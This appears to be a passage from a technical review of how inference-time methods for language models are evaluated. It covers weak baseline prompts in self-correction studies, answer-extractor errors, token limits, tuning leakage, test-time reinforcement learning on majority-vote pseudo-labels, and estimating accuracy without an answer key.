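Huang and colleagues found a clear case of a weak first prompt in Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output. In one test, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts and was scored on the share that appeared. The first prompt did not make clear that the passage had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model identify missing concepts and guided it to add them.

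Huang and colleagues reran these prompts on GPT-3.5. They then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the concepts, and ran the test again.

| First prompt | First answer (1 call) | After self-correction (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 |

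The added sentence did more in one call than self-correction did in seven, and self-correction then made the better answers worse. To see where the apparent gain came from, let $S_v$ and $S_c$ be the scores of the first answer under the vague and the clear prompt, and $S_{v \to f}$ the score after feedback on the vague prompt's answer. Then

$$S_{v\to f} - S_v = (S_c - S_v) + (S_{v\to f} - S_c)$$

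In the rerun this is 8.1 = 28.8 − 20.7. The first term is the gain from stating the task properly, which requires no second attempt. Only the second term could support self-correction, and it is negative.

Huang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should put equal effort into the first prompt and the feedback prompt, and give the complete task description in the first. Evaluators can do this by moving every requirement in the feedback prompt into the first prompt and measuring the baseline again. If they tried ten wordings of the feedback prompt, they should also try ten of the first prompt.

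Prompts for reasoning benchmarks rarely omit an obvious requirement. More often, one prompt gives the model more room to reason than another, as in the tests by Stav and colleagues, where only the revision prompt allowed step-by-step work. The requested answer format can also decide the result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model seemed to have lost commonsense ability, with a headline drop of 3.0 points. Asking the same 300 questions with a prompt that requested only the answer letter turned the loss into a gain of 1.7 points, and the paper withdrew the claim. On logic questions, however, the letter-only prompt lowered the original model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

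### A starting accuracy far below the developer's

The 25.5-point gain that Zhang reports for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K probably comes partly from a faulty baseline too. The model starts at 17.4%. Meta, its developer, reported 84.5% in 2024 with eight worked examples in the prompt, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) gives it a baseline of 85.7%. At Meta's figure, the model would answer about 1,115 of the 1,319 questions correctly, 885 more than the 230 in Zhang's first pass. Revision corrected 381 answers, so a working first prompt should help far more than revision did.

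Of the 28 models in Zhang's GSM8K results, 18 start below 50%, including Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9% and Gemma 3 27B at 21.2%. The eight DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4 reasoning models start between 54.6% and 95.5%. For reasoning models, Zhang describes a different procedure, which lets the model write out its reasoning and then asks separately for a short answer. This suggests that the procedure used for the other models caused the low scores.

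Going by the published counts, anywhere from none to all of Llama's 381 repairs could have been right answers that the program had failed to read, or solutions that were cut off shortly before they reached the right answer. Zhang counts a missing answer as wrong, but does not report how many answers were missing in this run or what the token limit was.

A surviving record for another model, OLMo-3-7B, is evidence against the simplest explanation, that many of Llama's first answers were unreadable. OLMo's initial accuracy is also low, at 40.4%, but only 18 of its 1,319 first answers were unreadable. If unreadable answers were equally rare for Llama, they could explain at most 18 of its 381 repairs, or about 5%. The rest could come from first responses that ran out of tokens or showed too little working, or they could be real corrections. Someone with the full text of those 381 first responses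 could sort them into these groups in an afternoon.

Comparing the baseline with the developer's published score is the easiest check in this section. A different prompt can easily explain a gap of a few points, but a gap of 67 points means something is broken.

### Finding the answer in the text

Most benchmarks use an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a response to compare with the answer key. Suppose the extractor looks for a number in a box, and the model ends the pencil question with "so the teacher has 9 pencils left". The extractor finds nothing, and the answer is marked wrong. If the review prompt repeats the request for a box, the model may write the same 9 inside one, and the evaluation counts this as a corrected answer.

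Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored the same stored responses twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. If $g_{\text{public}}$ and $g_{\text{fixed}}$ are the gains from training under the two scorings, the part due to format is

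$$D = g_{\text{public}} - g_{\text{fixed}}$$

For one 7-billion-parameter model on 500 grade-school science questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that accepted only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the more flexible one. The 20.8-point difference came from trained models boxing answers that the original model had stated in a sentence. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the flexible extractor reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from formatting. That share was 77% when language models read the responses instead.

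In a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. But for the 7B models, asking for boxed answers only reduced formatting's share of the gain from 86% to 79%.

The same test works for self-correction. An evaluator who has saved the first and revised responses can, with little extra work, rescore both with a second extractor and check whether the gain remains. Lyu found that the choice of public extractor changed the reported gain by a median of 15 points on identical responses.

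Formatting errors can lower frontier models' scores too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on linguistics olympiad problems with a scorer that compares answers line by line, so one missing line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Cleaning up the format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Many reported gains from voting, judging and revision are smaller than these increases.

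#### When the extractor finds the wrong thing

A more forgiving extractor can introduce errors. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a GSM8K extractor that looks for three standard ways of stating an answer and otherwise takes the last number in the text. Fewer than 0.1% of responses are unreadable under this rule, but almost any response to a math problem contains a number. If the model runs out of tokens just after calculating an intermediate result of 75, the rule will return 75, and the response will count as wrong rather than unreadable.

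Someone has to read a sample of responses to check that the extractor works, because a low rate of unreadable answers doesn't prove that it does. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, in which extraction succeeded 98.7% of the time and produced false positives 0.9% of the time.

That study leaves unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, whereas Zhang counts them as wrong. This choice can create or remove a gain. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are readable and 60 are right, while all 100 revised answers are readable and 75 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% if unreadable answers count as wrong, but stays at 75% if they are left out. Reporting the number of unreadable answers before and after revision lets readers check whether a gain could come from more answers being readable.

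A score below chance is another warning sign. Hariri and colleagues tested 27 models on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing gets about 10%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 6.7%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 3.1%. The 7B model scored 53.1% on a different benchmark with a more flexible answer extractor. Hariri and colleagues did not record why each response ended, so the low scores could come from the answer format, the token limit or both.

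### Asking for the answer again without asking for a review

An evaluator can find out how much of a gain comes from revision by comparing it with the gain from a reformat-only control, in which the model restates its answer in the required format without reconsidering it. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) ran several versions of this control, mostly on small Qwen3.5 models.

They begin by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

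$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{readable}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The first part is the net gain from questions where both answers are readable. The second is the share of questions where the first answer is unreadable and the revised one is right, and the third is the share where the first answer is right and the revised one is unreadable. All three are shares of the full set of questions, so they add up exactly.

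The split helped to explain why revision often seemed to lower accuracy under the original prompts. Those prompts contained a placeholder that models sometimes copied literally, and the review prompt led models to write a full new solution, which often ran out of tokens. Chen and colleagues wrote clearer prompts, asked for shorter revisions and raised the token limits. The table gives the effect of revision in percentage points, with the part due to recovered and lost answers under "format".

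| Model and benchmark | Original prompts | Of which format | Repaired prompts | Of which format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

In the first two rows, revision changes from harmful to helpful, and nearly all of the change comes from format. A researcher who ran only one set of prompts could have published either conclusion, depending on which set they chose. The other two rows fit this pattern less well. On ARC, a set of science questions, the format part moves in the opposite direction from the total. This may be another extraction fault, since in two ARC runs with the original prompts the extracted letter matched the model's restatement only 28% to 43% of the time.

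The wording of the review prompt had a similar effect. With Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, asking for a brief review of the answer raised accuracy by 10.5 points, while asking the model to work through every option again lowered it by 1.0. The net change among readable pairs was zero with both prompts.

#### Running the control

The split cannot prove that the model had already worked out the recovered answers before revising, because a model may change its answer and fix its format in the same revision. The control tests this more directly. Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable first responses and let the model continue for up to 32 tokens. With Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, under the original prompts, this produced the right answer for 63.5% of them, compared with 19.2% after two full rounds of revision.

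In six of eight usable tests, the short continuation recovered at least 80% as many right answers as revision did. Both exceptions involved Qwen3.5-4B. The continuation recovered 41% on MMLU, compared with 56% for revision, and 27% on CommonSenseQA, compared with 47%. Revision itself probably helped in these two tests.

A stricter version appends a request for the final answer to both the first response and the revised one, and allows only tokens that can form a valid answer, such as an option letter, so that every answer is readable. This cut the gain from revision on MMLU from 14.5 points to 5.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 10.5 to 4.8 for the 4B model. The remaining gain of roughly five points may be real improvement or may come from the extra request, which gives the model one more small chance to think. Either way, it is a better estimate of the value of revision than the original gains.

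Chen and colleagues also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the net change among pairs where both answers were readable was zero in all five runs. In four of those runs, at least a quarter of the first or revised answers were unreadable, so they are better evidence of how badly an evaluation of a large model can go wrong than of whether such models can correct themselves.

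### A default that keeps the first answer

In some procedures, the model is told to reply KEEP or CHANGE and to give a new answer only if it replies CHANGE. The program needs a rule for replies with no clear decision, and that rule can determine the result.

Zhang found this by checking the individual records for OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K. The same 533 answers were right before and after revision. Only 869 of the 1,319 replies contained an explicit KEEP. In another 432 cases, the program kept the first answer by default, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the model is unusually stable.

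The effect is larger in a diagnostic for Qwen2.5-32B, where 664 attempts to change an answer failed. Accuracy was 37.1% under the keep-or-change rule, close to the initial 37.9%, but 0.0% when the new answers were scored directly. Keeping the original answer when a change fails is legitimate and probably wise in a deployed system, but a harm rate of zero is then a result of the rule and not evidence of the model's judgement. Counting unreadable final answers doesn't detect this problem, because the answers that the program keeps are readable. The evaluator has to log the model's decision, the proposed answer and the returned answer separately.

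### Reasoning that reaches the token limit

A response that stops at the token limit may have no final answer, or one that the model gave before it finished reasoning. The second case is easy to miss. Zhang let Phi-4-reasoning-plus reason for up to 1,024 tokens per GSM8K question and then prompted it for a short final answer. Of the 1,319 first reasoning traces, 650 hit the limit, as did 546 of the revised ones, but only two first answers and four revised answers were unreadable.

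The number of correct answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216, as 27 wrong answers became correct and 31 correct answers became wrong. As Zhang notes, the model often had to answer in the middle of its reasoning. These counts are therefore poor evidence about what happens when it reconsiders a finished solution.

Revision also gives the model a second allowance of tokens. If the first attempt stops at 1,024 and the revision may use another 1,024, some of the repairs may come from the extra room. A single attempt with a limit of 2,048 is the natural control. (It also keeps the maximum number of generated tokens equal.)

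Responses can be cut off even when the token limit is very high. Hariri and colleagues allowed 81,920 tokens per response on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B never reached that limit at low effort, but at high effort it reached it in 2,399 of 14,880 responses (16.1%), which used about 197 million tokens in total. If all of these responses were marked wrong but would have been correct with more tokens, average single-attempt accuracy at high effort would be 16.1 points higher. The true effect is surely smaller, since a model that is still writing after 80,000 tokens is often stuck.

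To measure the effect of cut-off reasoning, an evaluator can save the reason each response ended, which most inference software reports, and rerun the responses that hit the token limit with the limit doubled. The higher limit has to apply to both the baseline and the method. If accuracy barely changes, the original limit was high enough. If the baseline catches up with the method, the method was mainly helping the model finish its responses. That can still be useful when a deployed system has a fixed limit per call, but raising the limit or asking for shorter reasoning may achieve the same gain with less compute.

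## Tuning prompts and settings when labels are few

Evaluators usually fix a vague prompt or a low token limit by trying several versions and keeping the best. If they compare the versions by accuracy on the test questions, the method depends on the test labels, even though it uses none at inference. This is tuning leakage, and it inflates the score. It also occurs when they use test accuracy to choose the temperature, the number of samples, a confidence threshold or whether to revise answers at all.

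### Twenty equally good prompts

In our own example, an evaluator writes 20 prompts for one model and tests each on 100 questions. Every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 70%, so choosing among them gains nothing. The scores still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If they are independent, the highest of the 20 will average 78.3%. On new questions, the prompt with that score will average 70%.

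In general, the best of $K$ equally good prompts with true accuracy $a$, tried on $n$ questions, will exceed $a$ by about

$$m_K\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For this example the formula gives 8.6 points, slightly more than the exact 8.3. The table gives the expected excess in points at 70% accuracy.

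| Questions | 5 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

In practice, the prompts' scores are correlated, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. If correctness has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two prompts, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho$ = 0.5 it falls from 8.6 points to 6.1, which is still larger than many of the gains from voting or revision in earlier sections.

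Usually some prompts really are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The winner will appear to lead the average prompt by about 10 points, but only 3²/(3² + 4.6²), or 30%, of that lead is real, so tuning has gained about 3 points. Scoring the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it removes the other 7 points from the measured gain.

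The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. If a new method gets 20 tuning tries and the baseline gets one, the new method starts with a lead of several points even if it is no better.

### Choosing a prompt from five examples

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) is the standard early study of this problem. In few-shot learning, a model learns a task from a handful of worked examples, often placed in its prompt. Many papers had reported impressive few-shot results after using far larger labelled sets to choose the prompt, a practice Perez and colleagues call tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the handful of examples is the only labelled data available, even for choosing the prompt.

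They tested two ways of choosing. Cross-validation hides each labelled example in turn, shows the model the others, and measures how much probability it gives to the hidden label. For $N$ examples with questions $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the score of a prompt is

$$\text{CV}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other examples})$$

The second criterion, minimum description length, shows the model only the examples that came earlier:

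$$\text{MDL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{examples }1\text{ to }i-1)$$

The lowest score is best in both cases. The second gets its name from information theory, where the sum of these negative logarithms is the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the questions and the model. Probabilities are more useful here than marking each answer right or wrong, because many prompts would get the same number right out of five.

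The main test used nine models, from one with 82 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The models completed factual sentences of 41 types, such as "The birthplace of Dante was", with about 12 candidate prompts per type and five labelled examples. Both criteria chose prompts that were only slightly more accurate than a random pick, and 5 to 7 points less accurate than the prompt with the best held-out accuracy. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 55% of the time. Cross-validation picked GPT-3's best prompt in 21% of cases, against 9% for a random pick. Neither more examples (up to 40) nor more computation consistently improved the results.

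The gap of 5 to 7 points is probably an overestimate. The best prompt's score appears to come from the same 120 or so test questions used to select it, so luck inflates the score, as in the 20-prompt example. The comparison with a random prompt doesn't have this problem, and it is the more damaging result.

A handful of labels is little help in choosing between prompts, as a rough calculation of our own shows. Suppose one prompt is right 75% of the time and another 70%, and we score both on the same number of labelled questions, breaking ties at random. If their errors are independent, the better prompt wins about 60% of the time with 10 questions, 79% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. Cross-validation gets more out of each example than counting right answers does, but five examples still provide little information.

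The models in that study are long out of date, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to wording, but accuracy measured on a small sample still has a large sampling error.

### Four amounts of labels

How much tuning an evaluation can support depends on which labels the tuner had. It also determines what the baseline may use.

| Labels available | What one may tune | What a fair baseline may use |
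|---|---|---|
| Hundreds or more from the same task | Any setting, including trained verifiers and gates | The same labels and as many trials |
| A handful from the same task | One or two settings with few values | The same handful, for instance as worked examples |
| Only from another task | Any setting, before the new task begins | Settings tuned on that same other task |
| None | Settings that can be judged without a key, such as the answer format | The same default prompt and the same unlabelled questions |

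Even when labels are ample, the tuner has to choose settings and score them on different questions. Zhang's newer program for training gates, the classifiers that decide whether to revise an answer, does this. It predicts each training question with a classifier trained on other training questions, uses those predictions to pick a threshold, and applies the fixed threshold to a separate evaluation set. Earlier versions searched for the threshold on the validation questions they were given. The newer program reports any question that appears in both the training and evaluation sets but keeps running, and it would be safer if it stopped. With this many labels, one could also train the model on them directly, which sets a stronger baseline. Perez and colleagues argue that a tuned method should be compared with an ordinary supervised method that uses the same total number of labels.

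A handful of labels is more useful for making a choice with large consequences, such as whether to revise at all, than for comparing ten similar wordings. The result also depends on which examples the tuner happened to have. Repeating the whole procedure with several different handfuls shows how much the result varies.

Tuning settings on another task avoids inflating test scores if the settings are fixed before testing. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) present HSIR, a method that trains models on their own solutions. They chose its threshold for discarding repetitive solutions by comparing results on GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and name no separate validation set, so tuning may have raised the scores on those two benchmarks. They did not use ARC or StrategyQA, two other reasoning benchmarks, to choose the threshold. After one round of training,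 a 1.5-billion-parameter model using HSIR beat a simpler self-training method by 2.7 points on ARC and 2.3 on StrategyQA. Its leads were 3.7 points on MedQA and 2.0 on GSM8K, so any inflation from tuning seems to have been small.

Without any labels, an evaluator can still count unreadable answers, cut-off responses and tokens, and can fix a prompt that produces too many of them. Claims to have used no labels are worth checking, though. CLIP is an image classifier known for its "zero-shot" accuracy, but Perez and colleagues found from its public code that the developers had tuned prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

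Comparing scores obtained with different numbers of labels can reverse the ranking of methods. ADAPET, a few-shot method whose developers tuned it on validation labels, scored 77.3% on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Two earlier methods, iPET and PET, scored 76.8% and 74.1%. When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's settings from 32 labelled examples, its average fell below both, to 73.0% with cross-validation and 73.4% with minimum description length. Picking those settings at random would have given 73.9%. A table that omits the number of labels used can therefore make a gain from extra labels look like a gain from the method.

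They ask researchers to report every prompt and setting considered, count every labelled example that influenced any decision, and say how many times they ran the final test, ideally once. Settings copied from an earlier paper on the same benchmark also need retuning, because that paper may have used the benchmark's labels to choose them.

### Training on the majority answer

Some methods go further than choosing settings without labels and change the model itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the unlabelled test questions as follows:

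1. The model writes 64 attempts at a question.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the program treats as correct.
3. The program keeps 32 of the attempts for training and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. An update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The updated model votes again on the next pass through the questions.

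The update in the main experiments uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the pencil question, the five attempts gave the answers 69, 9, 19, 9 and 79, so the pseudo-label is 9. Both attempts that gave 9 get +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. Training with the answer key would have assigned the same values. If three attempts had given 69 and two had given 9, the wrong attempts would get +0.82 and the right ones −1.22.

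Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. After training, its single attempts were more accurate on average than the original model's vote over 64 attempts. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as the same model trained on the true test answers.

Part of this improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training raised its accuracy on them to 71.2% and cut the average length to 624 tokens, so the original model was probably often failing to finish or to stop. That explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had a limit of 32,768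 tokens and still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Over 80 passes through AIME 2024, the model writes 5,120 attempts per question, and the updates take more compute.

#### Why wrong pseudo-labels can look harmless

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as the true labels would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, most wrong answers still differ from it and correctly receive 0. Only attempts that match the pseudo-label $\hat y$ or the true answer $r$ get the wrong reward, so the share of accurate rewards on such a question is

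$$1-p(\hat y)-p(r)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts giving each answer. The model's answers were so scattered that the leading one took 16.6% of attempts on average.

We think the 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. When a question's pseudo-label is wrong, the update reinforces only wrong attempts and makes all other attempts less likely, including the correct ones. Any benefit has to come from other questions, or from general habits such as finishing the solution.

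### When the majority is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong pseudo-label. For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote over $m$ attempts fails to return that most common answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

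$$U=B+(1-2B)V$$

More attempts shrink $V$ towards zero, so $U$ approaches $B$. The modal ceiling applies here too, but each update now also moves the model further towards whichever answer is most common.

In their experiments with five small models on six benchmarks, TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. When the same model trained on pseudo-labels for AIME 2025, almost all of them were wrong. The share of attempts giving the most common answer rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

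In that run, choosing the stopping point by how well the model's answers agreed would have selected the end, when the model performed worst. Anyone without labels who uses agreement to choose a prompt or a stopping point risks the same mistake.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, find the same rise and fall across methods that take their reward from the model's own votes or confidence. They argue that such rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps when its confidence matches correctness and hurts when it doesn't. The timing of the collapse depends more on the model's starting state than on engineering choices. He, Zuo and colleagues nevertheless consider training on small test sets safe, even when all the initial preferences are wrong. But TTRL collapsed on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, for two of the five models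 that Wang and colleagues tried. The two studies may have used different models and training lengths, but a small test set evidently doesn't always prevent collapse.

#### Attempts to catch a false consensus

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the same model check attempts that gave the most common answer, and drops the question from training unless most of the checks pass. It trains the model to check by treating the most common answer as correct and the rarest as incorrect. With plain TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the answers converged, while the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed at about 70%. With CoVerRL, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%.

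Across three models, CoVerRL beat TTRL by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 points over four benchmarks, but those figures include a round of checking and revision at inference. On first attempts alone, the lead was 2.7 to 3.8 points, which is the better estimate of what the training added. The checker still learns from the vote, so an error that nearly every attempt shares can make both wrong.

Wang and colleagues make gentler updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations, although in two of these every method collapsed. It can't detect when a decisive majority is wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a positive label only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most successors to TTRL still depend on how often an answer appears, so they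 too can fail when the majority is wrong.

Computing the pseudo-labels once, before training, avoids the feedback loop. Zhong and colleagues tried this with HSIR, whose main experiments use true answers even though the paper calls the data "unlabeled". Three Qwen2.5 models averaged 62.45% on MedQA and GSM8K at the start. One round of training raised the average to 69.16% with true answers and to 68.59% with majority answers from ten attempts, which is 92% of the gain from true answers. The method still relied on labels, because each model had first learned from about 1,000 worked solutions with correct answers. The result suggests that majority answers can provide most of the gain from true answers when a model is already fairly accurate.

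### Scoring a model that has seen the questions

TTRL's score on the questions it trained on is legitimate when those are the questions that need answering. For example, a company with 10,000 unlabelled questions could train on all of them and return the model's answers without an answer key. The score doesn't predict accuracy on questions that arrive later, because the model hasn't trained on them.

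An evaluator can measure both by randomly splitting the test questions into two halves, training on one without labels, and scoring the original and adapted models on each half. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the half used for training and from 40% to 52% on the other. Then about 12 points of the gain carry over to new questions, and the other 8 are specific to the questions used for training. Swapping the halves and repeating the run uses all the questions and shows how stable the result is. The evaluator should also report the accuracy of the original model's vote on both halves, since voting needs no training.

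Some of the studies already measure accuracy on new questions. Pan and colleagues trained on the MATH training problems without their answers and tested on other benchmarks, and Zhong and colleagues used separate test sets. Zuo and colleagues' main results come from the same questions they trained on, but they also tested each adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmarks it had not trained on and found substantial gains. Wang and colleagues report accuracy only on the questions used for adaptation.

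The number of training passes needs particular care because accuracy can rise and then collapse. Reporting the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy hides the collapse and uses labels to choose when to stop. Wang and colleagues instead fix the amount of training for each benchmark in advance and score the final checkpoint, since a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

Other settings can leak in the same way. Zuo and colleagues found that an unsuitable temperature or batch size could make training on AIME 2024 fail. In the failed runs, the model's outputs stayed unusually varied throughout, which a user could notice without an answer key. A collapse onto one wrong answer is harder to notice because, without labels, it looks like successful training. Detecting it requires some labelled questions that are kept out of both training and the final score.

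## Estimating accuracy when the evaluator also lacks labels

So far, the evaluator has had an answer key to score the method's answers after it finished. Many questions have no key. For example, a company may have 1,000 customer questions that nobody has answered, or a mathematician may pose an unsolved problem. The evaluator then has to estimate accuracy from the model's own answers, other models' judgements, or a few labels from an expert.

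### Agreement among samples

The cheapest stand-in for accuracy is agreement, the chance that two runs of the same procedure return the same answer. A model that can solve a problem tends to repeat its answer, so the two often rise together. But a model can repeat a mistake just as reliably. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $a$, two runs agree with probability

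$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

which is 68% when $a$ is 80% and also when $a$ is 20%.

A method can therefore raise agreement and lower accuracy at the same time. Take the invented benchmark from earlier in which the model's most common answer is wrong on 80% of the questions (the common-error ones) and right on the other 20% (the scattered-error ones). Voting over 100 attempts has these effects, by our calculation:

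| | Single attempt | Vote over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, common-error questions | 29% | 92% |
| Agreement, scattered-error questions | 16% | 99% |
| Agreement, whole benchmark | 27% | 94% |
| Accuracy, whole benchmark | 30% | 23% |

Agreement within a strategy can't be used to rank strategies or estimate a gain. An evaluator who used it as the score would report a 67-point gain for a method whose accuracy fell by 7 points.

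If two strategies return the same answer on 95% of questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than 5 points, because both get the same mark wherever they agree. Evaluators can calculate this limit without labels, and can use it to find out early on that a compute-heavy method isn't worth a full evaluation.

### What voting cannot reveal

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, a paper from November, put the problem with agreement precisely. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the model's two most common answers, out of $m$ possible ones. The chance that a vote over $b$ attempts fails to return the most common answer is at most

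$$(m-1)\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\big)^2\Big)^b$$

With 100 attempts and three answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, the bound is about 1%, whether or not the 60% answer is right. More attempts reduce random error, meaning departures from the model's most likely answer, but not systematic error, so accuracy approaches the modal ceiling.

Li and Long sampled nine attempts at each MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1 mini gave some wrong answer more often than the right one on 28.4% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 27.2%. With each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. (Attempts had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so cut-off reasoning may account for some of the wrong answers.)

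Their remedy is to calibrate with labels. Before looking at any data, the evaluator lists the candidate procedures and gives each a weight $P$, with the weights adding up to 1. After $n$ labelled questions, a procedure with observed error rate $\hat L$ has a true error rate $L$ that satisfies

$$\hat L\ln\frac{\hat L}{L}+(1-\hat L)\ln\frac{1-\hat L}{1-L}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac1P+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n\,n(n+1)}{\delta}\right]$$

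with probability at least $1-\delta$. The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are. On the right, the first term is the price of choosing among several procedures, and the second lets the evaluator stop labelling at any time.

On GSM8K, they used 659 labels to choose between votes of 1, 3, 5 and 9 attempts with GPT-4.1 mini. They chose the vote of five, which had an observed error rate of 3.9%, and the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most 10.9%. The error rate on the remaining questions was also 3.9%. If they had fixed the number of labels in advance, the guaranteed upper bound would have been 6.6%.

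An upper bound on one procedure's error does not measure an accuracy gain, and comparing two such bounds rarely shows which procedure is better. Li and Long found that ranking takes far fewer labels when the evaluator compares procedures question by question. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, 935 labels were enough to show that a vote over nine attempts beats a single attempt, while separate bounds needed about 21,000. All of these guarantees hold only for new questions that resemble the labelled ones.

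### Three judges and no answer key

When several judges mark the same answers, their agreements can reveal how accurate each one is. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, applying it to clinicians who disagreed about the same patients.

Suppose three judges mark each answer right or wrong. Judge $j$ gives the correct verdict with probability $a_j$, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the judges err independently. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so their rate of agreement $g_{12}$ satisfies

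$$g_{12}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),\qquad 2g_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

The three pairs give three such equations, and combining them isolates one judge:

$$2a_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right side is $\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

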